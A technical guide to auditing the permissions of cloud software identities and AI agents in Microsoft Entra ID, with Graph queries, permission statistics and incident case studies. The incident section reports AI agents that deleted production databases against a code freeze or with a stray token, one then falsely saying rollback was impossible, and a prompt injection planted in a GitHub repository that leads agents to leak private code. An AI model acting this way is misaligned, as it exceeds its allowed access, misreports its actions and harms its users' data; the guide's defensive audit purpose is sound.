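# Auditing the permissions of AI agents and managed identities in the cloud

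## What identities does software use in a cloud tenant, and how does it get permissions?

A permission audit of a cloud environment reviews which identities exist, what each one can do, and how much of that access its work requires. Some identities belong to people. Others belong to software that runs with nobody signed in, such as backup jobs, deployment scripts, connectors between business systems and, increasingly, AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the next step). Each of these programs signs in to the cloud under its own identity, and somebody gave that identity its permissions, such as permission to read mail or delete a database.

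Microsoft's cloud stores identities in a directory service, Microsoft Entra ID (called Azure Active Directory until 2023). A tenant is an organisation's own instance of that directory, together with the resources that trust it. These resources include the mail, files and chats of Microsoft 365 and the virtual machines, databases and storage of Azure. Customers group their Azure resources into subscriptions for billing and administration. *Role-based access control (RBAC)*, an introduction from the training company Pluralsight, explains that every Azure subscription relies on a tenant to establish who is making a request.

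In Entra ID, a software identity is called a "service principal". Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". An employee's user account is one kind of principal, and a service principal is the equivalent for a program.

### From registration to the first call

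Suppose a company wants a small program that runs every night, counts the messages that arrived in its invoices mailbox, and saves the count in an Azure storage account.

A developer first registers the program in Entra ID. This creates an app registration, which defines the application's name, globally unique application ID, credentials and requested permissions. Registering in the admin centre also creates a service principal, the identity that represents the program inside the tenant and receives permissions. A developer who registers the program through Microsoft's API has to create the service principal separately. Microsoft compares the app registration to a class in object-oriented programming and service principals to instances of that class. If the company sold its mail counter to two customers, the single app registration would stay in the company's home tenant, and each customer's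 tenant would have its own service principal with the permissions that customer's administrators had granted.

The program also needs a credential so that Entra ID can verify that a request comes from it. Microsoft supports three types. A client secret works like a password, and a certificate lets the program sign its requests with a private key. With a federated credential, the program presents a signed token from another identity system, such as a Kubernetes cluster, so it needs no secret stored in Entra ID. In a step called consent, an administrator then approves the permissions on the developer's list.

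When the program starts at two in the morning, it sends Entra ID its application ID, its credential and the name of the service it will call. In this case the service is Microsoft Graph, the web API for Microsoft 365 and directory data. Entra ID returns an access token, a string that the program attaches to its requests. The token expires after about an hour. Graph checks the permissions in the token and allows or refuses each request.

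The program cannot request a token with only some of its permissions. In the exchange that Microsoft's *Get access without a user* describes, the token contains every application permission for that service that an administrator has consented to. If an administrator once gave the counter permission to send mail as any user, tonight's token includes that permission too, although the program only needs to count.

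Entra ID issues tokens even to applications that hold no permissions, and leaves it to the service that receives the call to check what the application may do. In an example from Microsoft (2023), a newly registered application obtains a token for Graph but gets the error "Insufficient privileges to complete the operation" when it tries to list the tenant's applications. An auditor can therefore learn from sign-in logs that an identity is in use, but not what it can do.

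### Ordinary service principals, managed identities and agent identities

The mail counter has an ordinary service principal, the kind created through an app registration. Its weak point is the credential, because a developer can paste a client secret into source code or leave it on a laptop. Anyone who finds it can sign in as the program until the secret expires or somebody revokes it.

If the counter runs on an Azure virtual machine, the developer can avoid the problem with a managed identity, which is a service principal that Azure creates for a resource and whose credentials Azure handles. Customers cannot see those credentials, according to Microsoft's *What are managed identities for Azure resources?* The code on the machine gets its tokens through Azure and never handles a secret. Administrators grant permissions to a managed identity in the same way as to any other service principal,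 and those permissions can be just as broad.

Microsoft's *Explore managed identities* describes two types of managed identity, which differ in life cycle and sharing. Only one resource can use a system-assigned identity, which has the same name as that resource. Azure deletes the identity along with the resource. A user-assigned identity is a standalone object that an administrator can attach to many resources, and it remains until somebody explicitly deletes it.

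The second form suits a fleet of machines that all do the same work. An auditor has to look for identities that remain after every machine that used them is gone. The auditor also has to check whether machines that share an identity need the same permissions, because each machine gets every permission that any of them required.

An agent identity is a kind of service principal that Microsoft Entra Agent ID provides for an AI agent. According to Microsoft, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for all the agent identities created from it, which have no credentials of their own.

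Entra ID also supports legacy service principals, which were created before app registrations existed or with older tools. They can have credentials but have no app registration. Managed identities have none either, and a purchased application's registration is in its vendor's tenant. An auditor who checks only the "App registrations" page will miss all of these. Service principals are listed under "Enterprise applications".

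### Three systems that grant power

A service principal can get power from three separate systems, each with its own records.

| System | What it governs | Example | Where a grant can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| API permissions | Calls to one service, most often Microsoft Graph | Read mail in all mailboxes | Usually the whole tenant, for software acting in its own name |
| Entra directory roles | Users, groups, applications and other directory objects | User Administrator | The tenant, an administrative unit or a single object |
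| Azure roles | Virtual machines, storage, databases and other Azure resources | Reader | A management group, subscription, resource group or single resource |

The mail counter needs a permission from the first system to access the mailbox and one from the third to save its result, but it doesn't need a directory role.

By default, the second and third systems do not overlap. Global Administrator is the most powerful directory role, but according to Microsoft, its holder starts with no access to Azure resources. However, a Global Administrator can turn on a switch in the Azure portal to receive the Azure role of User Access Administrator over every subscription in the tenant, and can then grant access to anything in those subscriptions.

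The first and second systems overlap more, because an application can reach directory data through Graph with either a Graph permission or a directory role. In the 2023 walkthrough, the application that could do nothing then receives the User Administrator role. Its list of Graph permissions is still empty, but the role lets it create and manage users and groups. When several systems grant access, the grants add up, or as Microsoft puts it, "the most permissive wins!" An auditor who checks only one system can therefore easily underestimate what an identity can do.

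Some services also have their own, smaller permission systems. Exchange, which handles mail, has its own roles, and in Teams, the owner of a team can give an application access to only that team.

### One mailbox or all of them

API permissions come in two types, and a permission's type usually matters more than its name. A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user, and limits it to what that user may do. An application permission, also called an app role, lets software act under its own identity with no user present.

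The Graph permission Mail.ReadBasic, which covers basic properties of messages, has two entries with different identifiers in Merill's online catalogue of Graph permissions. The delegated entry reads "Read user basic mail", and the application entry reads "Read basic mail in all mailboxes". If Ana in accounts signs in to a mail program that has the delegated version, the program can read the basic properties of her messages. If the nightly counter has the application version, it can read those properties for everyone's messages in the tenant. A report that lists permission names without their type doesn't show this difference in access.

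Delegated permissions carry risk because their reach grows with the user's. Microsoft ranks Directory.AccessAsUser.All as the most privileged delegated permission, one that allows nearly every API operation in Entra ID. An application that holds it can do what the signed-in user can do in the directory, which is little for Ana and far more for a Global Administrator.

Microsoft divides AI agents in the same way. An assistive agent, typically a chat assistant, works for a signed-in user through delegated permissions, while an autonomous agent runs in the background under its own identity.

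The counter needs the application version of the permission because nobody is signed in when it runs at two in the morning. That version gives it access to every mailbox, although it needs only one. An Exchange administrator can narrow this access. In the method that Microsoft described in 2023, the tenant still grants the application permission, and a policy in Exchange then restricts the application to chosen mailboxes. The Graph records may therefore show "all mailboxes" for an application that can reach only one, so an auditor has to check Exchange too.

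Permission names follow a pattern of resource, operation and constraint, as in User.Read.All. The operation "ReadWrite" covers creating, updating and deleting, so a permission can let software delete data even if the word "delete" isn't in the permission's name.

### Consent, and the gap between asking and holding

Consent is a user's or administrator's authorisation for an application to use a permission. Users can often consent to delegated permissions over their own data, unless the tenant's policies forbid it, and an administrator can consent on behalf of everyone. Application permissions always require an administrator's consent. For application permissions on Graph, only a Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator can give that consent.

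Until that happens, the application has requested a permission but does not hold it. Quarkslab, a security company, gives the example of an app registration that lists the application permission User.Read.All before anyone has consented to it. The service principal cannot use the permission until an administrator accepts the consent prompt.

In Entra ID, the app registration lists the permissions an application requests in a property called requiredResourceAccess. The service principal holds the permissions that have been granted, with an app role assignment for each application permission and oauth2PermissionGrant records for delegated permissions.

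An auditor who relies on the app registration's list of requested permissions may report one that never received consent or, worse, miss one that is still in force. Edits to the list have no effect until an administrator consents again, so a developer can delete a permission from it and wrongly believe that the service principal has lost that access. Managed identities have no app registration and therefore no such list. An administrator creates each of their app role assignments directly, and those assignments are the only record to read.

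### Managing a resource and using what is in it

Azure roles work differently from API permissions. An Azure role assignment gives an identity a role at a specific place in the Azure hierarchy. The hierarchy has four levels: management groups contain subscriptions, which contain resource groups, which contain individual resources. A role assigned at one level also applies to everything beneath it, so an identity with the Reader role on a subscription can view every resource in that subscription.

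The word "scope" has different meanings in Azure and in OAuth, the protocol behind these access tokens. In Azure, it means where a role applies, which Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* defines as the group of resources that a grant of access covers. In OAuth, it means a delegated permission, such as permission to read the signed-in user's mail. "Assignment level" is a clearer name for the Azure meaning, and it leaves "scope" to OAuth. The word can mislead even in OAuth, because the "scope" field in the mail counter's token request only identifies the service, and the token that comes back contains application permissions.

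Azure roles can also cover two kinds of operation. Control-plane operations manage a resource, for example by creating a storage account, changing its settings or deleting it. Data-plane operations use what the resource offers, for example by reading and writing the files inside the account. Control-plane requests all go to Azure Resource Manager, while data-plane requests go to the address of the individual resource.

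Protection on one plane does not necessarily extend to the other. Microsoft gives the example of a lock that stops users from deleting a database but not from deleting the data in it with a query. Some data-plane operations also require different credentials, such as a login on the database server, so a list of Azure role assignments may not include everyone who can reach the data.

The mail counter has to write one file, which is a data-plane operation, but a hurried administrator might make it a Contributor on the whole subscription. That role grants full management of resources, except for a few actions such as assigning roles to others, so the counter could delete every virtual machine in the subscription.

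### Least privilege and the three questions of an audit

That last grant violates the principle of least privilege, which predates the cloud. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term to mean that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the rule applies even when nobody means harm. Their second reason was that fewer programs hold each privilege, which leaves fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse.

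To apply the rule to a tenant, an auditor has to find out which identities exist, what each one can do, and what each one needs. For the mail counter, the list of service principals shows that the identity exists. Its app role assignments, directory roles, Azure role assignments and any restriction in Exchange together show what it can do, which might be "read basic mail in all mailboxes, and manage nearly everything in one subscription". It needs to count the messages in one mailbox and write one file, but none of those records contains that information. The auditor has to get it from the developer or work it out from what the program does.

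## How common are excessive permissions, and what damage have they done?

The mail counter with a Contributor role over a whole subscription was an invented example, but many real identities have similarly broad access. More than 85% of the companies in Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) had identities with over-permissive Contributor roles. It is harder to measure how much of the access in a typical cloud is excessive, because a permission is excessive if its holder doesn't need it, and logs don't show what a holder needs. Published figures instead measure permissions that went unused, settings that nobody changed, or managers' answers to a survey.

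### Permissions granted and permissions used

The most quoted figure, that cloud identities use only 1% of the permissions they hold, comes from the same report. Microsoft compared permissions granted with permissions used in more than 500 risk assessments across Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, counting people as well as software. Software identities, which Microsoft calls workload identities, used less than 5% of their permissions. More than 80% of these identities were inactive, meaning they had used no permissions for 90 days.

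Microsoft also sold a product for finding and removing unused permissions, Entra Permissions Management, and the report closes by inviting readers to try it. Microsoft doesn't explain how it chose the 500 assessments or averaged over them, and companies that agree to a risk assessment may not be typical.

Even at face value, the 1% figure is slightly odd because it is a share of a very large number of permissions. The three clouds offered over 40,000 permissions between them, and more than half of the identities were what Microsoft calls super admins, with access to every permission and every resource. An identity that held all 40,000 would have to use 400 of them to reach 1%, and hardly any program uses that many. The percentage therefore depends heavily on how often administrators grant all-encompassing roles. That is a serious problem, but an auditor learns more about it from the share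 of identities that are super admins (over 40% of whom were software) than from the 1%.

A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) drew on data from 209 million identities in its customers' clouds. These identities used 2% of their permissions, and the software identities among them used 3%. The share of software identities that were inactive had halved, from 80% to 40%, which Microsoft credits partly to its own product. The report puts the ratio of software to human identities at ten to one, but its own counts, 174.3 million software and 34.5 million human, make it about five to one.

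Other measurements are similar. In Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The security company Permiso found in 2022 that users and roles used 5.3% of theirs, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use*. Vendors of tools that check cloud security used 11%. The companies behind these figures all had something to sell, but they compared permissions granted with permissions used rather than collecting opinions, and their results roughly agree. It is fairly safe to believe that most cloud identities hold many times the permissions they use, but unwise to rely on any particular percentage.

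### A default that almost nobody changed

The 99.8% figure comes from academic research funded by the US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting service. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository, such as a developer submitting code for testing. Each run receives a temporary token for that repository, which at the time had read and write access by default.

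The researchers searched the workflow files for the field that changes the token's permissions. Only about 900 files, or 0.2%, had it. The other 99.8% used the default permissions, and the researchers counted all of them as overprivileged.

The study therefore measured a setting without testing what each workflow needed, and its sample probably overrepresented workflows that needed to write. The researchers found repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's bot account, which appears when a workflow changes something in a repository or calls GitHub's interface. They acknowledge that this left out workflows that do neither. The setting was also new, since GitHub introduced finer permissions for these tokens in 2021 and the activity data used to select the sample ends in July of that year.

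Koishybayev and colleagues argue that a pipeline for testing and deploying code mostly has to read the code, not change it, and GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, gave its pipelines no write access to code by default. In February 2023, GitHub called its old default "too permissive" and switched to read-only tokens for new organisations and new personal repositories (GitHub, 2023). It did not change the setting for existing ones, and a new repository in an existing organisation inherits that organisation's setting. Later that year, GitHub wrote that a significant number of workflows still had tokens with full write access that they didn't need.

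Both famous numbers are now cited without these details. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite them in a single sentence as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. That conclusion is probably right, but one number is a rate of use and the other is a count of unchanged defaults. An auditor can't work out from either how many permissions are safe to remove.

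### What managers report about AI agents

The most quoted figures on AI agents in 2026 are weaker evidence, because they come from surveys in which nobody inspected a grant.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted it for Cequence, a company that sells protection for AI agents. All the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. The 65% combines the 29% who reported measurable impact with the almost 36% who reported a near miss that they caught in time. Even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

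As TechInformed describes it, the survey's figure covers agents that acted outside their "intended scope or authorized access", which combines two different failures. An agent that uses a permission it holds in a way nobody wanted may well have an excessive permission. But if an agent gets past its permissions, the access control has a flaw that reducing those permissions would not fix.

According to Cequence, 94% of the survey's respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access in the first place. Mascellino adds that 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. At least 41% of respondents were therefore confident about the access of agents they could not reliably list. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped for good or indefinitely, and many had left credentials and production access behind.

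The second survey had 1,100 respondents in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of them now leave to AI decisions and actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. This is often shortened to "70% let agents act without human sign-off", which overstates the finding, because a company that stopped reviewing one minor kind of change could answer yes. In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

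Illumio, which sells software for limiting what systems on a network can reach, published that survey. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) breaks down the survey's figure of 76% of organisations with an AI-related security issue or warning sign. About a quarter reported an agent or tool that connected to systems without approval, and about as many reported AI that reached data it shouldn't have. But the most common item, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed, which an AI system can make without any permissions.

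Other vendors got even higher numbers. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) takes the figure in its title from ServiceNow. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix asked 600 chief information security officers and found "AI agent insider risk" at 95% of companies. The results range from 65% to 95% because each vendor asked about a different event. They are decent evidence that managers are worried and that many have no list of their agents, but they can't replace a count of permissions.

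### Midnight Blizzard

Individual incidents are better evidence of harm because the damage can often be traced to a particular permission grant. In one of the clearest cases, Microsoft's security team detected an intrusion into the company's corporate systems on 12 January 2024. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) attributes the attack to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-sponsored group.

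The attackers guessed the password of an account in a test tenant and from there took over an old test application. The application was registered in the test tenant but also had a service principal with elevated access in Microsoft's corporate tenant. A credential on an app registration works in any tenant where the application has a service principal, so controlling the test registration let the attackers act in the corporate tenant.

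The attackers then registered more applications and created a user in the corporate tenant to consent to the new applications. They used the old application to grant the new ones the full_access_as_app role on Exchange Online, which gives access to every mailbox in a tenant. With that role, they read Microsoft employees' email.

Microsoft did not name the permission that made the old application so powerful. In *Microsoft Breach*, Robbins (2024), a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, tried to infer it from what the attackers did. Robbins notes that a service principal can give app roles to others only if it holds one of a few very powerful directory roles or the Graph app role AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All. Robbins considers the app role most likely because its holder can grant itself any other app role without a consent step, including the one needed to create a user. Microsoft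 hasn't confirmed this inference, but any of the possible roles would amount to control of the tenant.

The attackers assigned full_access_as_app to their new applications during the attack, so no earlier inventory could have contained those grants. But an audit could have caught the older grant, which let a legacy test application give out permissions in production. The application probably didn't need that power. A list of the corporate tenant's service principals and their roles would have shown both the grant and the application's registration in another tenant. Robbins recommends looking for that combination. Some matches will be legitimate, since companies such as Okta sell applications that do privileged work in their customers' tenants. To find full_access_as_app, an auditor has to check role assignments on Exchange as well as Graph.

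### Salesloft Drift

The permissions exploited in the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft were at least partly necessary. Salesloft's product Drift is a chat assistant for company websites. Customers connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records, and each connection gives Drift an OAuth token. Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers used stolen tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. It later put the number of potentially affected organisations above 700. The attackers searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services.

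Attackers stole the text of support cases from Cloudflare, one of the victims. Customers sometimes paste credentials into these cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

A sales chat tool has to look up contacts and save conversations, but it is less clear that it has to read years of support cases. A customer who had questioned that access beforehand might have lost much less. The grants were in Salesforce's list of connected applications, so an inventory of the Microsoft Entra ID tenant alone would have missed them. A company that had stopped using Drift could have removed the connection, but one that used it every day would have reviewed the grant and kept it. No customer's audit covers the vendor's systems, where the tokens were stored.

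### AI agents that deleted production data

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the production database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

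An agent that builds an application needs to change a database, but it can do that on a development copy. The harmful permission was write access to production, and the freeze didn't limit that access because it was only an instruction to the agent. Zorz says such guardrails depend on the AI following its instructions, while an allow-list enforced from outside works even when it doesn't. A list of the agent's database connections would have shown the access to production. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

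Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, described an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent, running one of Anthropic's Claude models in the editor Cursor, had hit a credential problem in a test environment. While looking for a workaround, it found an API token in an unrelated file, though nobody had meant the agent to use it. The token was for managing web domains at Railway, the company's hosting provider, but Railway didn't limit its tokens to particular operations, so the agent could also use it to delete the storage volume that held the database and backups. Railway later recovered the data.

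Managing domains plainly did not require permission to delete storage. An auditor reading an inventory might still have missed the risk, because the token's stated purpose was harmless. To catch it, the auditor would have had to know that every such token had full permissions and that the agent could read the file where this one was stored.

Excessive permissions can also let an agent leak data. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack, reported by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, in which somebody plants an instruction in a public GitHub repository. An agent that reads the instruction can copy its user's private repositories into public view. In their example, a coding assistant has a broad personal token that gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository.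 They conclude that a token restricted to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. Anyone who reviews the user's GitHub tokens can see the broad token, but it wouldn't appear among the service principals in Entra ID.

### An attack that needed no excess

Some attackers don't need excessive permissions. GitHub gives public repositories free computing time to run their workflows. Until 2021, a stranger could propose a change that contained a new workflow, and GitHub would run it before anyone had reviewed it. Koishybayev and colleagues describe an attacker who used this to mine cryptocurrency, with a workflow that started a batch of machines for every proposed change.

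The weakness was that strangers could start workflows, so auditing the repository's tokens would not have helped. GitHub already withheld write access from runs that came from a stranger's copy of a repository, and cryptocurrency mining needs no access to the code. GitHub now requires a maintainer to approve a first-time contributor's workflows before they run. The researchers doubted that this would be enough, because an attacker can get a harmless change accepted first, or hide the mining code in a test script that an existing workflow already runs.

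## How do you list every service principal and the application permissions it holds?

Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft's mailboxes through a grant that a complete list of service principals and their permissions would have shown. The Entra admin centre shows permissions for only one application at a time, and Quarkslab found no built-in view of all the grants in a tenant. An auditor with more than a few dozen applications to check has to collect the records through Microsoft Graph, using a script or a ready-made tool.

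The basic collection uses six kinds of call, and all of them only read.

| What to list | Graph call | Narrowest permission |
|---|---|---|
| Service principals | `GET /servicePrincipals` | Application.Read.All |
| App role assignments on one service | `GET /servicePrincipals/{id}/appRoleAssignedTo` | Application.Read.All |
| Names of that service's app roles | `GET /servicePrincipals/{id}?$select=appRoles` | Application.Read.All |
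| Delegated grants | `GET /oauth2PermissionGrants` | Directory.Read.All |
| Active directory roles | `GET /roleManagement/directory/roleAssignments` | RoleManagement.Read.Directory |
| Eligible directory roles | `GET /roleManagement/directory/roleEligibilityScheduleInstances` | RoleEligibilitySchedule.Read.Directory |

Directory.Read.All works for every call in the table except the last, so two permissions are enough for the whole table. A third, AuditLog.Read.All, gives access to sign-in data, which the script in Practical 365's *Detecting Malicious Apps that Steal Graph Permissions* also reads. An auditor who runs the calls as a signed-in user also needs a directory role. Directory Readers is enough for every call except the one that lists eligible roles, for which Microsoft requires a role such as Global Reader or Security Reader.

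A script that runs on a schedule has no signed-in user, so it needs the application versions of these permissions. Its own service principal will then appear in the inventory with permission to read the whole directory.

### Service principals by type

The first call returns at most 100 service principals per page, so a tenant with 2,000 of them takes 20 pages. Microsoft's *servicePrincipal resource type* lists five values for each object's servicePrincipalType: "Application" for an ordinary application, "ManagedIdentity" for a managed identity, "Legacy" for an application without an app registration, "ServiceIdentity" for an agent identity, and a fifth for Microsoft's internal use. The same page still refers to "three different values", and older scripts may also handle only three and drop the agent identities. The call also returns the service principals of agent blueprints, which a script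 can recognise by their object type, agentIdentityBlueprintPrincipal.

Every service principal has two identifiers. The appId belongs to the application and is the same in every tenant, while the id, also called the object ID, is unique to the service principal. Grant records use the object ID, so searching them by appId finds nothing, even if the application holds permissions.

### One app role assignment, field by field

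Microsoft's *Get appRoleAssignment* includes a sample record for Postman, a program that developers use to test APIs. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| principalId | 2a8f9e7a-af01-413a-9592-c32ec0e5c1a7 | The identity that holds the permission |
| principalDisplayName | Postman | That identity's name |
| principalType | ServicePrincipal | The kind of holder, which can also be a user or a group |
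| resourceId | 7408235b-7540-4850-82fe-a5f15ed019e2 | The service where the permission applies |
| resourceDisplayName | Microsoft Graph | That service's name |
| appRoleId | df021288-bdef-4463-88db-98f22de89214 | The permission |
| createdDateTime | 2023-02-24T17:01:47Z | The date of the grant |

The record gives the permission's ID but not its name. To find the name, the auditor opens the service principal whose object ID matches the record's resourceId, here Microsoft Graph, and searches its appRoles property for the entry with the permission's ID. That entry is User.Read.All, which lets Postman read the profile of every user in the tenant, even when no user is signed in.

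A script can build the lookup table once for each service and reuse it for every record. Office 365 for IT Pros, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, has a script for managed identities that does this and adds a label such as "[Teams]" to each permission from outside Graph. The label is worth copying because different services sometimes use the same permission name.

Graph's service principal has a different object ID in each tenant, so a resourceId copied from somebody else's script won't work. Its appId, 00000003-0000-0000-c000-000000000000, works in every tenant. Quarkslab warns that people misread the appRoles property, which lists the roles a service offers to others, not the roles it holds. For the mail counter from earlier, appRoles would be empty even if the counter could read every mailbox. Microsoft's *appRoleAssignment resource type* explains that an all-zero appRoleId means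 the holder has access to the application without any particular role. A script should not report it as an unknown permission.

The app registration's list of requested permissions can't replace these records. Besides the mismatches described earlier, an application can hold a permission that was never on the list, because an administrator or a program with enough privileges can create an assignment directly through Graph. Microsoft warns that such grants take effect immediately, without review or confirmation.

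### Two directions of query

The auditor can list assignments by client or by resource. A call to a client's appRoleAssignments returns every application permission that the service principal holds. This works well for examining a single suspicious application, but a tenant with 2,000 service principals needs 2,000 of these calls after fetching the 20 pages that list them.

Calling appRoleAssignedTo on a resource returns every principal that holds a role on it. One query on Microsoft Graph's service principal lists every service principal with an application permission on Graph. The results may run to several pages, but the number of pages depends on how many assignments exist, not on how many service principals the tenant has.

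A query on Graph alone misses permissions on other services, such as full_access_as_app on Exchange Online. To find them all, the auditor repeats the query for every service principal whose appRoles property isn't empty. The first call already returned that property, so identifying these service principals takes no extra calls. If 60 of the 2,000 service principals offer app roles, this takes 60 queries plus any additional pages, compared with 2,000 from the client side.

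The resource-side query also returns groups that hold a role. Microsoft treats a group's direct members as holding the role too, so the auditor should replace each group with those members.

### Delegated grants

Delegated permissions are in a separate collection, oauth2PermissionGrants, with a different format. Each record covers one application and one API, and its scope field lists the permissions in a single space-separated string. The clientId field identifies the application, which may act for any user in the tenant if consentType is "AllPrincipals", or only for the user identified by principalId if it is "Principal".

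The number of records is therefore a poor measure of access. If 300 employees each consent to the same calendar application, they create 300 records that may all be harmless. The sample in Microsoft's *List oauth2PermissionGrants (delegated permission grants)* has only two records, both for the same application and valid for all users, but one of them lists 34 permissions in a single string. The seventh is Directory.AccessAsUser.All, which gives the application the signed-in user's own access to the directory. A script has to split the string before it can search or count the permissions.

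A long string of permissions can be harmless. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Report Delegated Permission Assignments for Users and Apps* (2024) gives Graph Explorer, Microsoft's tool for trying out Graph calls, as an example of an app with consent for many permissions. That is normal where developers use it to test different APIs, but somebody should still check whether they need all of those permissions for every user.

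Delegated grants have no date field. An auditor can date future grants with Microsoft's delta query, which returns only the grants that were added, changed or removed since the last query. They can date older grants only from audit logs, if the organisation still has them.

### Directory roles, including eligible ones and those held through groups

A directory role assignment consists mainly of a principalId, a roleDefinitionId and a directoryScopeId, which is "/" for the whole tenant. The principal can be a user, a group or a service principal, but Microsoft's list of fields doesn't include one for its type. Adding `$expand=principal` to the call makes Graph return the principal's object, which includes the type.

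*Audit Azure AD (Entra ID) Role Assignments*, a page from the Microsoft 365 developer community PnP, includes a January 2026 script that is meant to provide "complete visibility". The script sorts the holders by a field called principalType. If Graph doesn't return that field, as Microsoft's documentation suggests, the script leaves every holder's name blank and labels every assignment "Direct", including those that belong to groups. Even when it works as intended, it lists groups without their members and leaves out eligible roles.

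Graph's transitiveRoleAssignments call includes roles that come through groups. In Microsoft's example, a user called Alice holds User Administrator both directly and through one group, and Helpdesk Administrator over part of the directory through another. An administrator who saw only the direct assignment and removed it would not reduce Alice's permissions. The same can happen with a service principal in a group.

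The call is awkward to use at scale because it accepts only one principal at a time. Microsoft documents it in the beta version of Graph, which isn't supported for production use. Without the header `ConsistencyLevel: eventual`, Graph returns "404 Not Found", which a poorly written script could record as "no roles". It is usually quicker to find the groups in the ordinary list of role assignments and read the members of each one.

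Eligible roles come from Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a Microsoft service that lets people activate a role for a set time when they need it. The roleEligibilityScheduleInstances call lists these eligibilities, although Quarkslab writes that an auditor has to read PIM's logs or ask users to activate their roles one by one. The roleAssignmentScheduleInstances call gives start and end times for active assignments, so the auditor can tell permanent roles from temporarily activated ones.

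Eligibility matters mostly for the people who manage applications, because a person has to activate an eligible role. Microsoft does not allow applications to have eligible assignments for Azure roles. An organisation can make a group eligible for a role, or it can give the group the role permanently and make people eligible to join the group. In the second case, the role appears as active and the eligible people are not yet members, so the auditor also has to check who is eligible to join.

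### What each row should contain

An inventory is easiest to work with when it has one row per grant and repeats the identity's details on each row. Each row needs the identity, its type, the service, the permission, the owner, the publisher tenant, the credentials, the last sign-in and the grant date.

In Entra ID, an owner is a user or service principal that may modify the object, and not necessarily the person who can explain why it exists. The owner column should include these technical owners, because ownership is a way of controlling an application, but the auditor should also add the name of somebody who answers for the application. Microsoft recommends at least two owners, and Graph can filter for service principals with fewer. For managed identities, the alternativeNames property contains the subscription and the full ID of the Azure resource, which usually leads to the right team.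 The service principal's free-text notes field, which holds up to 1,024 characters, is a sensible place to record what the program is for.

The appOwnerOrganizationId property holds the ID of the publisher tenant, which is the tenant where the app is registered. It applies only to service principals backed by an application, and managed identities have none. A script that flags every value other than the organisation's own tenant ID may therefore flag all managed identities as foreign.

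The createdDateTime of an assignment shows when the permission was granted, which can be much later than when the application was created. In a sample row from Practical 365, an application called PS-Graph dates from August 2016 but received User.ReadWrite.All in August 2019. The script's report to administrators lists the newest applications first, on the reasoning that they are more likely to have permission problems. A dangerous new grant to an old application would appear far down that report, so sorting by grant date makes more sense.

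The last sign-in comes from sign-in data, and shows only that the identity is still in use.

### Secrets that the admin centre does not show

Developers normally add a secret or certificate to the app registration, where the admin centre displays it. Somebody with enough access can also add one directly to the service principal, but only through Graph, and the admin centre doesn't show it. When Quarkslab added a secret this way, the app registration's list of passwords remained empty. An auditor who checks only registrations would therefore miss the secret, which lets anybody who has it sign in as the application.

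The remedy is to read passwordCredentials and keyCredentials on every service principal as well as on every app registration. Both properties come with the list of service principals, but Graph leaves out the public keys unless the script requests keyCredentials by name. Graph limits requests that do so to 150 a minute for each tenant. Twenty pages of results fit within that limit, but a script that makes a separate call for each of 2,000 service principals needs more than 13 minutes.

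Applications that use SAML, an older standard for single sign-on, keep a certificate on the service principal to sign their tokens, so a certificate there can be legitimate. If a service principal has a client secret but doesn't use SAML, it's worth asking whoever runs the application about the secret.

Federated credentials are also easy to miss, because Graph leaves them out of the application object it returns, although the admin centre shows them. A script has to call a separate endpoint, `federatedIdentityCredentials`, for each app registration. User-assigned managed identities can have these credentials too. Quarkslab calls the corresponding endpoint for service principals undocumented, but Microsoft now documents it for managed identities. A single query can find every managed identity that has a federated credential and therefore trusts an outside identity.

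### Applications controlled from another tenant

The credential column can't be complete for an application from another tenant, because its app registration, and normally its credentials, are in the publisher's tenant, where the customer can't read them. Entering "held by publisher" shows that the credentials are unknown to the customer, whereas an empty cell could be mistaken for that of an internal application with no credentials.

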